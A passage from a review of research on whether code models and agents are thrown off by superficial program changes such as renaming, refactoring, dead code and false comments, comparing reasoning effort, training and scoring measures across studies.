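Some of the refactorings are also not superficial under the strict definition. A new check on a returned value changes what a program does when the call fails, which the project's tests may never trigger. Zhu and colleagues used one known input to confirm that each variant still contained the known flaw, but a more cautious program may leave fewer ways to expose the flaw, which could make the task itself harder. This can explain only part of the loss, since the agents lost on average 38.0% of their successes on refactorings that reorganise structure, slightly more than the 36.0% they lost on those that add caution.

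### Renaming that costs under one point and renaming that costs 40

Random names lowered the agents' score by 0.7 points in Evolve-CTF, while renaming lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 40 points in the study of refactoring. Both tests involve agents, security and models at or near the frontier of their time, so the difference needs an explanation.

The studies used different kinds of new names. Honarvar and colleagues used strings of random characters in several languages and programming words glued together. Most of these names have no useful meaning, so a model can easily ignore them. Zhu and colleagues describe their new names as confusing, which means they can mislead a model. Shen and colleagues found the same contrast between placeholders and misleading names in their tests on short programs.

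The size of the code differed even more. Each Evolve-CTF puzzle is small enough for an agent to read in full, and the encryption routine in one of them is about 15 lines long. The CyberGym projects are whole libraries and applications. One of the 21 refactorings renames functions and types but keeps the old names as aliases, and it changed a median of 7,215 lines in about 100 files. An agent can't read a project of that size within its budget, so it has to use names to decide which files to open.

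The refactoring with aliases offers a rough way to separate the two causes. An agent imitating a programmer chose the new names, so they should make sense, and the old names remain available. GPT-5.6 Sol still fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, compared with a fall to 23.3% when the names were confusing. Most of the harm thus seems to come from changing names in a large project at all, and a smaller part from the new names being bad. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of only 6 to 7 points when they replaced names throughout large Python projects, but their agents had a written issue to start from. The explanation remains a guess because no study has varied the names while holding the size of the code fixed.

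An agent can repair bad names, however. Zhu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the altered project before searching it, and in one condition told it which change they had made. On textbook rewrites, this recovered 25.9 points on average. That average probably covers only renaming and recursion, the two changes that lowered scores severely, because across all six it would put the agent well above its score on the originals. On the six refactorings in this test, the rewriting recovered 3.5 points. Renaming lowers scores severely but is easy to fix, since a model can read a function and give it a sensible name. Refactored code already looks like normal code, so an agent has little to clean up.

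### Code that moves to another file

Here is the counting function after a common refactoring. A programmer has moved the comparison into a function of its own, in a separate file that other parts of the project can share:

```python
# limits.py
def exceeds(value, limit):
    return value > limit
```

```python
# counting.py
from limits import exceeds

def count_above(numbers, limit):
    total = 0
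    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if exceeds(numbers[i], limit):
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

After the refactoring, `count_above` still returns 3 for the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 4, so the change is superficial by the definition used so far. But suppose the comparison had mistakenly used `>=` instead of `>`. Anyone who read the original `count_above` could have seen the mistake. After the refactoring, `count_above` looks correct, and the mistake is in a file that the reader may never open. The change should hardly matter if a model receives both files and has to state what the function returns. It could matter more if the model has to find the mistake, because the mistake is no longer in `count_above`.

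Real flaws are often already spread across functions. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a language model was given the code of 138 functions with known security flaws, along with a summary of each flaw. For 99 of them (71.7%), it judged that the function's own code was not enough to establish the flaw. In most of those cases, the missing evidence was in another function that the flawed one called. A refactoring that moves a few lines between functions changes how much evidence an agent sees at once, even though the program behaves the same.

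Agents also miss much of the relevant code before anyone refactors it, and a refactoring that adds places to look makes this worse. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents large development tasks. Depending on the agent, they opened between 46.4% and 86.4% of the files that the reference solution changed. For functions, the range was 31.9% to 83.1%.

A drop in a model's performance after code moves between files counts as sensitivity, because the model gets a different result on the same program. It is weaker evidence that the model misunderstands programs, since a human reviewer with an hour would also find fewer mistakes in a project where each check sits in another file. Failing to follow the call with both files open would count against the model, but none of these experiments isolates that failure.

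The best counterevidence on refactoring comes from ordinary programming tasks. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of projects that behave alike under their tests but differ in how tidy the code is. Agents made three of the pairs by degrading a clean project, for instance by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which makes the tool that measured tidiness.

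The agent passed an average of 91.3% of hidden tests on the tidier code and 92.1% on the messier code. Three of the six pairs were private, so memory of public code can't explain the similar pass rates. The agent did less work on the tidier code, reading 7.1% fewer tokens and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often. The token saving came mainly from the 14 tasks that spanned several modules, where it read 10.7% fewer tokens. On tasks that centred on one very complicated function, the tidier version split its logic into more, smaller functions, and the agent opened 11% more files without saving any tokens.

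Pass rates this close to the ceiling leave little room to detect a benefit, and differences for single projects ranged from 6.5 points in favour of the messier version to 5 points in favour of the tidier one. Still, a loss of a third of the successes, as in the security tests, would have been obvious. The difference in tasks probably explains the contrast. Trivedi and Schmitt told the agent what behaviour to add, so it could search for related words, make the change and run the project to check it. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a large codebase and no hint of what was wrong with it. Refactoring appears to make agents do more work in both settings, but to reduce their success mainly when they don't know what they are looking for.

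### Larger budgets and early wrong answers

If refactoring only added work, a larger budget should restore the lost successes. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the two most damaging refactorings from each of the three groups, raising the limit from $1 to $8 per task. On the original projects, success stopped rising at $2. On the refactored projects, it rose from about 30% at $2 to about 42% at $4, then stayed about 20 points below the originals even at $8. They correctly conclude that more computation doesn't close the gap, but doubling the budget from $2 to $4 did reduce it by more than a third.

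The rest of the gap involves a different kind of failure from the one in Evolve-CTF, where agents nearly always ran out of tokens while still working. Zhu and colleagues read 109 failed runs on six tasks. In 80% of them, the agent submitted an answer that demonstrated no flaw and stopped with money left. In the other 20%, it exhausted the budget. The failed runs were also shorter than the successful ones, averaging 7,091 output tokens against 8,685. About 70% of the runs on the six refactorings failed with a $2 budget, so exhausted budgets would account for about 14 points of lost success, close to the roughly 12 points that larger budgets recovered.

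## Whether reasoning makes code models steadier

Superficial changes to a program don't alter the result when a computer runs it. A model that worked through the code as a computer does should also be insensitive to these changes, and this is the main reason to expect reasoning to help.

Developers can get more reasoning out of a model by training it to reason, which changes its weights. Users can do so without changing the weights, by asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought or, with many reasoning models, by raising the reasoning effort so that the model reasons for longer about the same question. Comparing a model with its reasoning-trained successor usually mixes the effects of training and reasoning length, because the successor writes out its steps unasked while the older model answers at once.

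### Following a program one line at a time

Here is the counting function again, with placeholder names and one piece of dead code, a loop over the empty range `range(0)`:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in range(len(a)):
        for e in range(0):
            c = c - 1
        if a[d] > b:
            c = c + 1
    return c
```

To work out `f([3, 8, 5, 9], 4)`, a model can keep track of the current values and update them after each line. It starts with `c` at 0. On every pass it skips the inner loop, compares one number with 4, and adds 1 to `c` if the number is larger:

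| `d` | `a[d]` | Is `a[d] > 4`? | `c` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | yes | 3 |

The function returns 3. This procedure doesn't depend on the variables' names, since the model uses `c` only to look up a value. Each decision is also small, because a language model can reread what it has written and needs only the latest values and one line of code to take the next step. Without the steps, it has to produce the 3 directly, and a name like `count_above` is then a useful hint.

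A model can still make a mistake where dead code sits next to real code. Suppose it notices that the inner loop never runs, but then takes the `if` to be part of that loop. It would conclude that `c` never changes and answer 0. DeepSeek-V3 made this mistake on one of the variants Lam and colleagues built for CodeCrash. It correctly dismissed three pieces of dead code, but then treated the line that affected the result as part of an empty loop and answered 0 instead of 2.

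Long traces also give more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, then a trace of n steps is entirely right with probability

- qⁿ

With q at 0.99, a trace of 20 steps is right 82% of the time and one of 40 steps 67% of the time. Renaming adds no steps, so it should hardly affect a model that traces, but dead code and roundabout loops do add steps. Spiess and colleagues found a similar decline when they counted the decisions (loop checks and conditions) evaluated as each CRUXEval function runs. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Only Gemini 3 Pro did not get worse as the number of decisions grew.

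### Asking ordinary models for their steps

CodeCrash tested 17 ordinary models, all from 2024, with a prompt that demanded only the answer and with a second that asked the model to execute the program step by step. The second prompt reduced the average relative drop for every kind of change, but by very different amounts. The drop went from 24.6% to 14.6% for the combined structural change, from 19.7% to 6.2% for a comment stating a wrong answer, and only from 23.6% to 19.6% for misleading print statements.

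Steps also raised accuracy on the originals a great deal, so the improvement looks smaller in points. The table compares the smallest and largest models in four families, and the two Gemini 1.5 models, under the combined structural change:

| Model | Accuracy on originals, answer only → with steps | Drop in points, answer only → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% → 81.5% | 16.3 → 10.7 |
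| GPT-4o | 68.8% → 91.8% | 13.6 → 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.7% → 73.0% | 16.7 → 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% → 86.0% | 16.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% → 44.7% | 7.9 → 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% → 78.4% | 11.0 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% → 58.2% | 15.1 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% → 82.8% | 13.9 → 10.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% → 75.2% | 8.6 → 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% → 87.2% | 13.3 → 6.5 |

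The larger model lost fewer points in three of the five pairs when the models gave only an answer, and in all five when they wrote out steps, with wide margins in the GPT, Claude and Gemini pairs. Size therefore seems to protect a model mainly when it can write out its reasoning. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, lost more points with steps than without, perhaps because writing out steps helps a model that traces unreliably on tidy programs, but much of that gain disappears when clutter lengthens the trace.

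Some of the remaining loss may come from the experimental set-up. Lam and colleagues discarded step-by-step answers longer than 2,000 tokens, which penalises variants that take more steps to trace. They also asked each question only once in this condition.

The print statements did so much damage because models copied them into their traces. Qwen2.5 72B worked out every count correctly for a function that counts characters, but an inserted line printed a claim that the function returns an empty list. The model repeated that claim in its trace and answered with an empty list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once traced a function correctly to 4 but answered 3, because a comment at the end gave 3 as the return value.

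Telling a model to ignore comments helped mainly when it also reasoned step by step. On the LiveCodeBench programs with false comments, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1% with step-by-step reasoning, but only from 39.7% to 41.8% without it. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 92.1% on the clean programs, so the instruction recovered only about half of the points lost to the false comments.

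### Training a model to reason

DeepSeek trained each of its R1 Distill models from an ordinary open model, so researchers can compare a model before and after reasoning training. Spiess and colleagues tested three such pairs on the CRUXEval functions. They rewrote the code by swapping operands, swapping blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops and inserting dead code. Separately, they gave the variables common but irrelevant names.

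| Model | Originals | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| R1 Distill 1.5B | 40.0% | 40.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 62.6% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| R1 Distill 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

Reasoning training nearly doubled average accuracy on the originals, from 29% to 56%, but the losses in points from rewriting and renaming changed little. Rewriting lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points before the training and 2.1 after it. Renaming lowered it by 2.3 points before and 3.5 after. As a share of accuracy, the loss to rewriting fell from 8.9% to 3.8% and the loss to renaming from 8.0% to 6.2%.

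Most of these drops are small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting lowered Llama's accuracy from 37.9% to 34.6% and its R1 version's from 66.1% to 61.7%, and neither drop was statistically significant. The scoring may also overstate the accuracy of models that write at length, since a response containing several answers counted as correct if any one of them was right. The pairs support the conclusion that this training made the models much better at the task and, at most, slightly steadier.

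Training aimed at code did not do better. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron models learned from reasoning about programming-contest problems. The 14-billion-parameter version fell from 68.6% to 57.9% under rewriting, and its 10.8-point loss was the largest of any open model in the table. The 7-billion version lost 9.8 points, more than a fifth of its accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, an ordinary model the same size as the larger Nemotron, lost only 3.2 points. Renaming lowered each Nemotron model's accuracy by less than 3 points, so they struggled mainly with rearranged code. One would expect this from models that trace programs but make mistakes fairly often. Contest training teaches a model to write its own solutions, which may do little to help it follow other people's code.

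Structural changes to the CodeCrash programs barely affected the stronger reasoning models. The table shows results on the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, where one question is worth about 0.2 points. Token counts are averages per answer. In the last column, the program contained a comment with a plausible but wrong return value.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Drop, combined structural change | Tokens, originals → structural change | Drop, wrong answer in a comment |
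|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 0.6 | 240 → 543 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 0.2 | 1,084 → 2,632 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 1.3 | 906 → 1,618 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 0.2 | 1,518 → 2,488 | 1.0 |

On CRUXEval, none of the four configurations lost more than 1.8 points to the structural change. By comparison, GPT-4o writing out its steps lost 7.9 points on LiveCodeBench. The reasoning models stayed accurate but used between 1.5 and 2.4 times as many tokens on the structurally changed programs, and up to 3.5 times as many when a comment gave a wrong answer, which would raise the bill for users who pay by the token.

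More reasoning effort nearly eliminated o3-mini's loss from structural changes, but increased the loss caused by comments giving a false answer from 19.6 to 28.4 points. Some of the extra failures at high effort may be answers that hit the 20,000-token limit, although the average length of 3,767 tokens is too low for this to explain all of them. Longer thinking also gives the model more chances to return to the comment and doubt its own result.

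QwQ-32B occasionally spent much longer rechecking its answer. It produced more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 questions, and only when the code contained a false answer. In one run that Lam and colleagues examined in detail, the model computed the correct answer, −1, twice, then noticed a comment that gave 12 and began rechecking its work. It reached −1 several more times, searched for combinations of numbers that would add up to 12, wrote that it was confused, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until it reached the token limit. Ordinary superficial changes don't give the model a specific wrong answer to reconcile with its own.

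### Why did GPT-5.2 lose 23 points?

Spiess and colleagues found quite different results on frontier models. GPT-5.2 answered 99.2% of the original CRUXEval questions correctly, but its score fell to about 76% when they rewrote the programs or renamed the variables. The score of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model from the same company, fell far less, and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell at all. Taken at face value, GPT-5.2's drop would mean that one of the best reasoning models of late 2025 was more sensitive than all but a few weak 2024 models on the same functions.

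Spiess and colleagues also varied things other than the code. They gave the same programs new inputs, and they altered the prompt so that it asked the model to track types and to consider whether the program might crash. Their tables, put side by side, show something strange:

| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Code rewritten | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
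| Variables renamed | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| New inputs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Altered prompt | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| New inputs and altered prompt | 96.9% | 76.0% | 99.3% |

The last three rows cover the 684 programs for which Spiess and colleagues could generate ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 scored between 75.8% and 79.6% in every row except the first. The altered prompt covered the same programs and inputs as the first row, but it lowered the score by as many points as rewriting the code did.

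Real sensitivity doesn't explain these results well. GPT-5.2 would have to be sensitive to the code's structure, names and inputs and to the wording of the question, and lose roughly the same amount of accuracy each time. Two such weaknesses together should also lower the score more than one, but with both new inputs and an altered prompt GPT-5.2 scored 76.0%, almost the same as with the altered prompt alone. The results look more like a steady accuracy of about 76% on these programs, with one unusually high score.

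Memorised answers could produce such a score. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and a model that had seen its answers in training would do well on the original questions and worse on new ones. The results on new inputs support this explanation, since a model that could really execute the functions should handle another input about equally well, as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did. The results with the altered prompt are harder to explain this way. The program and input were unchanged, so a model that had memorised the answer should still have given it, unless it could recall the answer only after the exact published prompt. Spiess and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 had begun to predict crashes that never happen, and found that it had in about 4% of the cases it previously got right, which accounts for a small part of the 23-point loss.

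The settings may explain why the usual score was only about 76%. Spiess and colleagues ran the three models at their default settings, to copy how developers use them, and did not state the reasoning efforts. Their prompt told the model to give only the answer, so GPT-5.2 may have answered without working through the problem if it reasons little or not at all by default. Two pieces of evidence suggest that it does reason little by default. First, Honarvar and colleagues could adjust the reasoning of some models, and they describe those models' default settings as minimal. One of them was GPT-5.1, which came out a month before GPT-5.2. Second, 76% is about what one would expect from a strong model that answers without reasoning step by step. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.5% when they gave only an answer, whereas o3-mini, which reasons, scored 97.6% even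 at low effort.

The clustering of GPT-5.2's errors also fits. It answered correctly on every input for 56% of the programs, compared with about 10% if its errors on new inputs had fallen at random. Some programs were evidently easy for it and others hard whatever the input, much as we would expect if it could follow simple functions at sight but not complicated ones.

If all the runs used the same settings, however, those settings cannot explain the first row, because a model that answers with little reasoning should not reach 99.2% on the originals. Memorised answers could have raised that score, or the first run could have used a different default from the later ones. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a numerically compressed version of a larger model and that the compression helped it generalise. This might explain Nano's steadiness, but not why a new prompt lowered GPT-5.2's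 score so much.

GPT-5.2's estimated sensitivity therefore depends almost entirely on the baseline. Rewriting lowers its score by 22.8 points from a baseline of 99.2%. If the baseline is instead the 76.2% it scored on the originals with the altered prompt, rewriting doesn't lower the score and renaming lowers it by half a point. The second comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but the first is no better founded. With either baseline, GPT-5.2's drop is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't make models steadier.

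GPT-5 Nano provides better evidence that a model that reasons can still be sensitive to superficial changes. Its 97% score on the originals suggests that it was working through the programs, and neither new inputs nor a new prompt affected its score, so memorization and prompt wording are unlikely explanations. But it lost 9.3 points when the programs were rewritten and 3.3 when names were changed, on functions of 3 to 13 lines. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3.4 points to rewriting, which was also statistically significant, and 0.9 to renaming, which was not. However, o3-mini at low effort lost only 1.8 points on the same benchmark under the harsher combined change in CodeCrash. The two studies used different rewrites and different models, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

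### Programs without any meaningful names

Output prediction lets a model reason by imitating a computer. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, tested a more abstract kind of reasoning about code, and the names turned out to matter a great deal more. Their benchmark, TF-Bench, has 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a programming language in which every function has a type signature that says what kind of value it takes and what kind it returns. The model sees a function's code and the signatures of whatever it calls, and has to state the function's own signature. Here is a small example of the task:

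```haskell
even :: Integral a => a -> Bool
not :: Bool -> Bool
odd n = not (even n)
```

The first line says that `even` takes any kind of whole number and returns true or false. The second says that `not` takes true or false and returns the same kind of value. So `odd` must take a whole number and return true or false, and its signature is `odd :: Integral a => a -> Bool`. He and colleagues then replaced every name that could carry meaning, including the names of the types:

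```haskell
f1 :: T1 t1 => t1 -> T2
f2 :: T2 -> T2
f3 f4 = f2 (f1 f4)
```

The answer is now `f3 :: T1 t1 => t1 -> T2`, by the same reasoning. He and colleagues graded answers by having the Haskell compiler prove that the model's signature was equivalent to the correct one, so naming the type variables differently did not count as an error.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 81.9% with the names and 52.7% without them. It kept 64% of its accuracy, the largest share among the leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, kept 45%. These losses are many times larger than those from structural changes on CodeCrash, which lowered reasoning models' scores by at most 1.8 points.

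Three of the models let He and colleagues switch reasoning on and off, which comes close to isolating its effect, since the developer and the model stay the same:

| Model | With names, reasoning off → on | Without names, reasoning off → on | Share of accuracy kept, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% → 86.7% | 35.6% → 44.2% | 44% → 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% → 90.4% | 46.8% → 55.9% | 53% → 62% |
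| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% → 83.5% | 30.3% → 51.1% | 39% → 61% |

Reasoning helped more on the nameless programs in all three cases, so it did reduce sensitivity. He and colleagues express this as a ratio:

- reasoning effectiveness = gain without names / gain with names

The ratio is 1.4 for Qwen, 3.4 for Claude and 3.9 for Gemini. It is fragile because the models already scored 78% or more with the names and had little left to gain. Claude gained 2.65 points there, or about five functions out of 188, and two more functions would have lowered its ratio to 2.4. The raw scores are more informative. All three models still lost more than 30 points with reasoning switched on.

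Part of this loss probably comes from the model losing access to memorized answers, not from trouble following the code. Haskell's standard library functions appear in textbooks, and a model that has memorized the signature of `map` does not need to infer it. Renaming removes that shortcut, so the model has to infer the signature, perhaps for the first time. The score with the original names would then overstate how well the model reasons, and the drop would overstate how much its reasoning depends on names.

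The kind of training again made a difference. In three comparisons, further training on mathematics raised accuracy on the nameless programs by 7 to 12 points, each time more than on the ordinary ones. Training on code had mixed effects, raising the larger DeepSeek-V2's accuracy on the nameless programs from 11.2% to 36.7% but lowering a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model's from 19.7% to 11.2%. He and colleagues suggest that code training can teach a model to rely on names. This is worth testing, but the results are too uneven to establish it.

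Misleading names reduce accuracy more than uninformative ones, even in models that reason. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked small models to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. The 7-billion-parameter R1 Distill model scored 63.8% on the originals and 64.2% with uninformative names, but 51.8% when the names were meaningful but wrong. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2% on the same three versions. What the names suggested would not affect a model that only looked up values by name, so these models were evidently still interpreting the code as they traced it. In an earlier study, fifty computer science students scored 40.5% on the same functions and 38.0% with the misleading names, a much smaller drop.

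Le and colleagues also tried control-flow flattening, which cuts a function into numbered blocks and adds a loop that picks the next block to run. The R1 Distill model fell to 57.0%. Flattening makes the tracing itself harder, since the model has to keep track of an extra value to know where it is. The figures come from only 20 functions and average over prompts that include deliberate distractions, so they are better for comparing versions than for judging how good the models are.

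### Turning up the effort in security tasks

Agents let researchers vary effort on much larger problems, and there the results are less encouraging. Honarvar and colleagues ran four models on their altered security puzzles at both default and high reasoning. They report pairwise scores, which give the chance that a configuration does better than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen version of a puzzle, with a tie worth half a win:

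| Model | Default reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% | 47.6% |

GPT-5.1 did better at the higher reasoning setting, as one would expect if its default involves little reasoning, while Gemini did worse. Both differences are probably real, since the 90% confidence intervals of each model's two scores do not overlap. The other two models' scores barely changed. The puzzles' token limit may have hidden some benefit, since longer reasoning uses up the limit faster.

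We also can't tell from these scores whether more reasoning makes an agent less sensitive, because they average over all 24 versions of each puzzle. A model could raise its score by improving equally on clean and cluttered code. Honarvar and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's success on each version separately. High reasoning helped a lot on one family of puzzles and made little or no difference on most of the others.

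Zhu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol on original and refactored projects, with a fixed budget of $2 per task. On the original projects, the agent found 20.0% of the flaws without reasoning, 63.3% at high effort and 58.3% at maximum effort, where longer thinking probably used up too much of the budget. On the refactored projects, its best result was 33.2%, at maximum effort. The gap between original and refactored projects was at most 20 points without reasoning, about 33 points at high effort and 25 points at maximum effort.

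Measured by the drop in points, reasoning made this agent more sensitive to refactoring. This is mostly because it greatly improved results on the original code without a similar improvement on the refactored code. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that more effort in a wrong direction does not lead the agent to the right one. Their failed runs support this reading, since most ended with a confident but useless answer and money left over.

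The selection of tasks exaggerates the contrast, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all of them on the original code at extra-high effort, so reasoning was bound to improve results on the originals, but not necessarily on the refactored versions. On a random set of tasks, the originals would have gained less from extra effort, and the gap might have widened less too. The sweep also appears to use only about ten tasks.

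These results do not contradict the tiny losses of reasoning models on CodeCrash. When a model can see the whole program and has to predict what it returns, it can reason through the execution instead of guessing, and more reasoning leads to fewer errors. An agent looking for an unknown flaw in a large project first has to choose which files to read, and reasoning longer about the wrong file does not help.

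### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Testing one model at several levels of reasoning effort on the same programs would settle most of this question. Using one model removes the differences in size, training and developer that complicate every comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The programs should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have memorised the answers. Researchers should test the model on each program in its original form and with placeholder names, misleading names, rewritten structure and a combination of these, all under the same prompt. They should set the output limit high enough that long reasoning traces rarely hit it, and count the cases where they do.

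The competing explanations predict different results. If reasoning reduces sensitivity, the loss should shrink steadily as reasoning effort rises, and fall to almost nothing for placeholder names, which add no steps. If GPT-5.2 lost points because it was answering with little reasoning, it should score around 76% on both originals and variants with reasoning turned off, and far higher on both with it turned on. If memorised answers produced its 99.2% score, then with reasoning off it should do much better on the old CRUXEval originals than on new programs of the same difficulty.

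The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose it used 800 programs, and at one effort level rewriting them turned 24 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The net loss is 16 programs, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √32, or 5.7 programs, which is enough to show that the loss is real. But the difference between the losses at two effort levels has a standard error of 8 programs, or 1 point, because it includes the uncertainty of both. The experiment could then tell two effort levels apart only if their losses differed by about 2 points or more, and the best reasoning models already lose less than that on short programs. It would need several thousand short programs, or longer ones on which the models still make mistakes.

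## Whether a falling score measures sensitivity

Researchers infer sensitivity from the gap between a model's scores on original programs and on their variants. The gap's apparent size depends on the measure. Its cause is also uncertain, because a score can fall when the model no longer recognises a published program, when results vary randomly between runs, or when researchers picked tasks that the model did well on in their original form.

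### One set of results, three trends

Spiess and colleagues gave the same short functions, original and rewritten, to models of very different strength. The last three columns of the table follow from the first two:

| Model | Originals | Rewritten | Drop in points | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88% | 34.55% | 3.33 | 8.8% | 1.05 |
| R1 Distill 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% | 4.47 | 6.8% | 1.13 |
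| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 3.45 | 3.5% | 5.5 |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the drop in points stays roughly flat, the relative drop shrinks by more than half, and the error ratio rises fivefold. The relative drop therefore fits the view that sensitivity fades, while the drop in points fits the view that it persists. The view that sensitivity moves to other kinds of change depends less on the measure, since GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 63.3% to 36.8% on refactored projects is large by all three.

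As with the *CodeCrash* results, the drop in points measures the extra failures, and the relative drop estimates how likely a rewrite is to make the model fail a task it could do before. The error ratio matters most to people who rely on a model without checking it, because it measures how many times more often they will act on a wrong answer.

*Too Big to Fool* (2024), a study of how models of different sizes resist misleading prompts, argues for using the relative drop because a loss of 5 points matters more for a model that starts at 60% than for one that starts at 80%. The error ratio gives the opposite ranking, with the same loss counting as larger for the model that starts at 80%.

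The error ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the accuracy A on the originals:

- largest possible error ratio = 1 / (1 − A)

If Llama had failed on every variant, its error ratio would have been only 1.61, whereas Gemini's could have reached about 130. This measure is therefore heavily biased towards finding a strong model more sensitive than a weak one.

Gemini's ratio of 5.5 also rests on very few mistakes. The published percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers on about 790 originals and 30 on 712 variants. With 4 wrong answers on the originals the ratio would have been 8.3, and with 8 it would have been 4.2. If the two counts are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 2.3 to 13. Gemini almost certainly makes more mistakes on rewritten code, but there are too few mistakes to tell whether it makes twice as many or ten times as many. There are also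 fewer variants than originals, presumably because some functions contain nothing to rewrite, so a little of each model's drop may come from comparing slightly different sets of programs.

The relative drop can also understate sensitivity, because it nets losses against gains. Suppose that rewriting turns 20% of Llama's right answers wrong and 7% of its wrong answers right. Llama loses 7.6 points and gains 4.3, for a net loss of 3.2, close to its actual loss. Its relative drop would be under 9%, even though a fifth of its right answers became wrong. Gemini has almost no wrong answers that a rewrite could turn right, so its net loss is nearly its full loss. If weak models gain and lose answers like this, sensitivity falls faster with model strength than the relative drops suggest.

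Counting how often the answer changes at all avoids netting answers that become correct against answers that become wrong. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) relies mainly on output consistency for this reason, and reports similar trends for every other measure tried. The others it describes are the relative drop and the standard deviation of a model's scores across versions of a question. Inconsistency, relative drop and standard deviation all tend to shrink as a model approaches perfect accuracy, so their agreement doesn't resolve the objection based on the error ratio.

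### Programs that a model has seen before

Most of the programs in these studies were public before the models were trained, so a model may remember some of the answers. Suppose a model can work out the fixes for 60 of 100 published bugs and remembers the fixes for another 20. If renaming the variables prevents it from recognising those 20, its score falls from 80% to 60%, even if it handles unfamiliar names perfectly well. A drop in score can therefore combine lost recall with sensitivity to the change itself. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the published CRUXEval questions may be partly due to memory.

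Memory of this kind is common. Chen and colleagues had people reveal the issue descriptions from SWE-bench Verified to several models a piece at a time, without giving the models access to the projects. Each model gave correct details that were not in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files, on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, it recalled specific lines of the fix or details of the tests.

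In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such familiarity contributes to program repair. They used 217 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java projects. Two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, each ran with six models. Both systems return compiler errors and test results to the model so that it can try again. The table shows the range across the 12 combinations:

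| Version of the bug | Bugs with a fix that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Published original | 53.9% to 83.0% |
| Names replaced by meaningless hashes | 21.7% to 57.6% |
| Names replaced by readable alternatives | 28.1% to 55.8% |
| New bug of the same pattern in a short new program | 72.4% to 94.5% |
| New bug with the same cause in another real project | 2.9% to 23.1% |

The last two rows use bugs that no model could have memorised, but these bugs also differ in difficulty from the published ones. The short new programs fit in one file and have simple generated tests. When Ma and colleagues inspected fixes for 50 of these bugs by hand, only 34% to 56% of the bugs had a valid repair. In the other real projects, the model had to handle unfamiliar dependencies. Neither row shows how the models would have done on the published bugs if they had not memorised them.

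Comparing meaningless new names with readable ones is more informative. Readable names did not recover much of the lost score, as they should have if the models had struggled mainly because the new names were meaningless. Neither kind of renaming gave better scores in all 12 combinations. The drop seems to come largely from losing the original names, as one would expect if those names helped the models recall memorized material. But a language model wrote the readable names, which could mislead and so may have lowered scores too.

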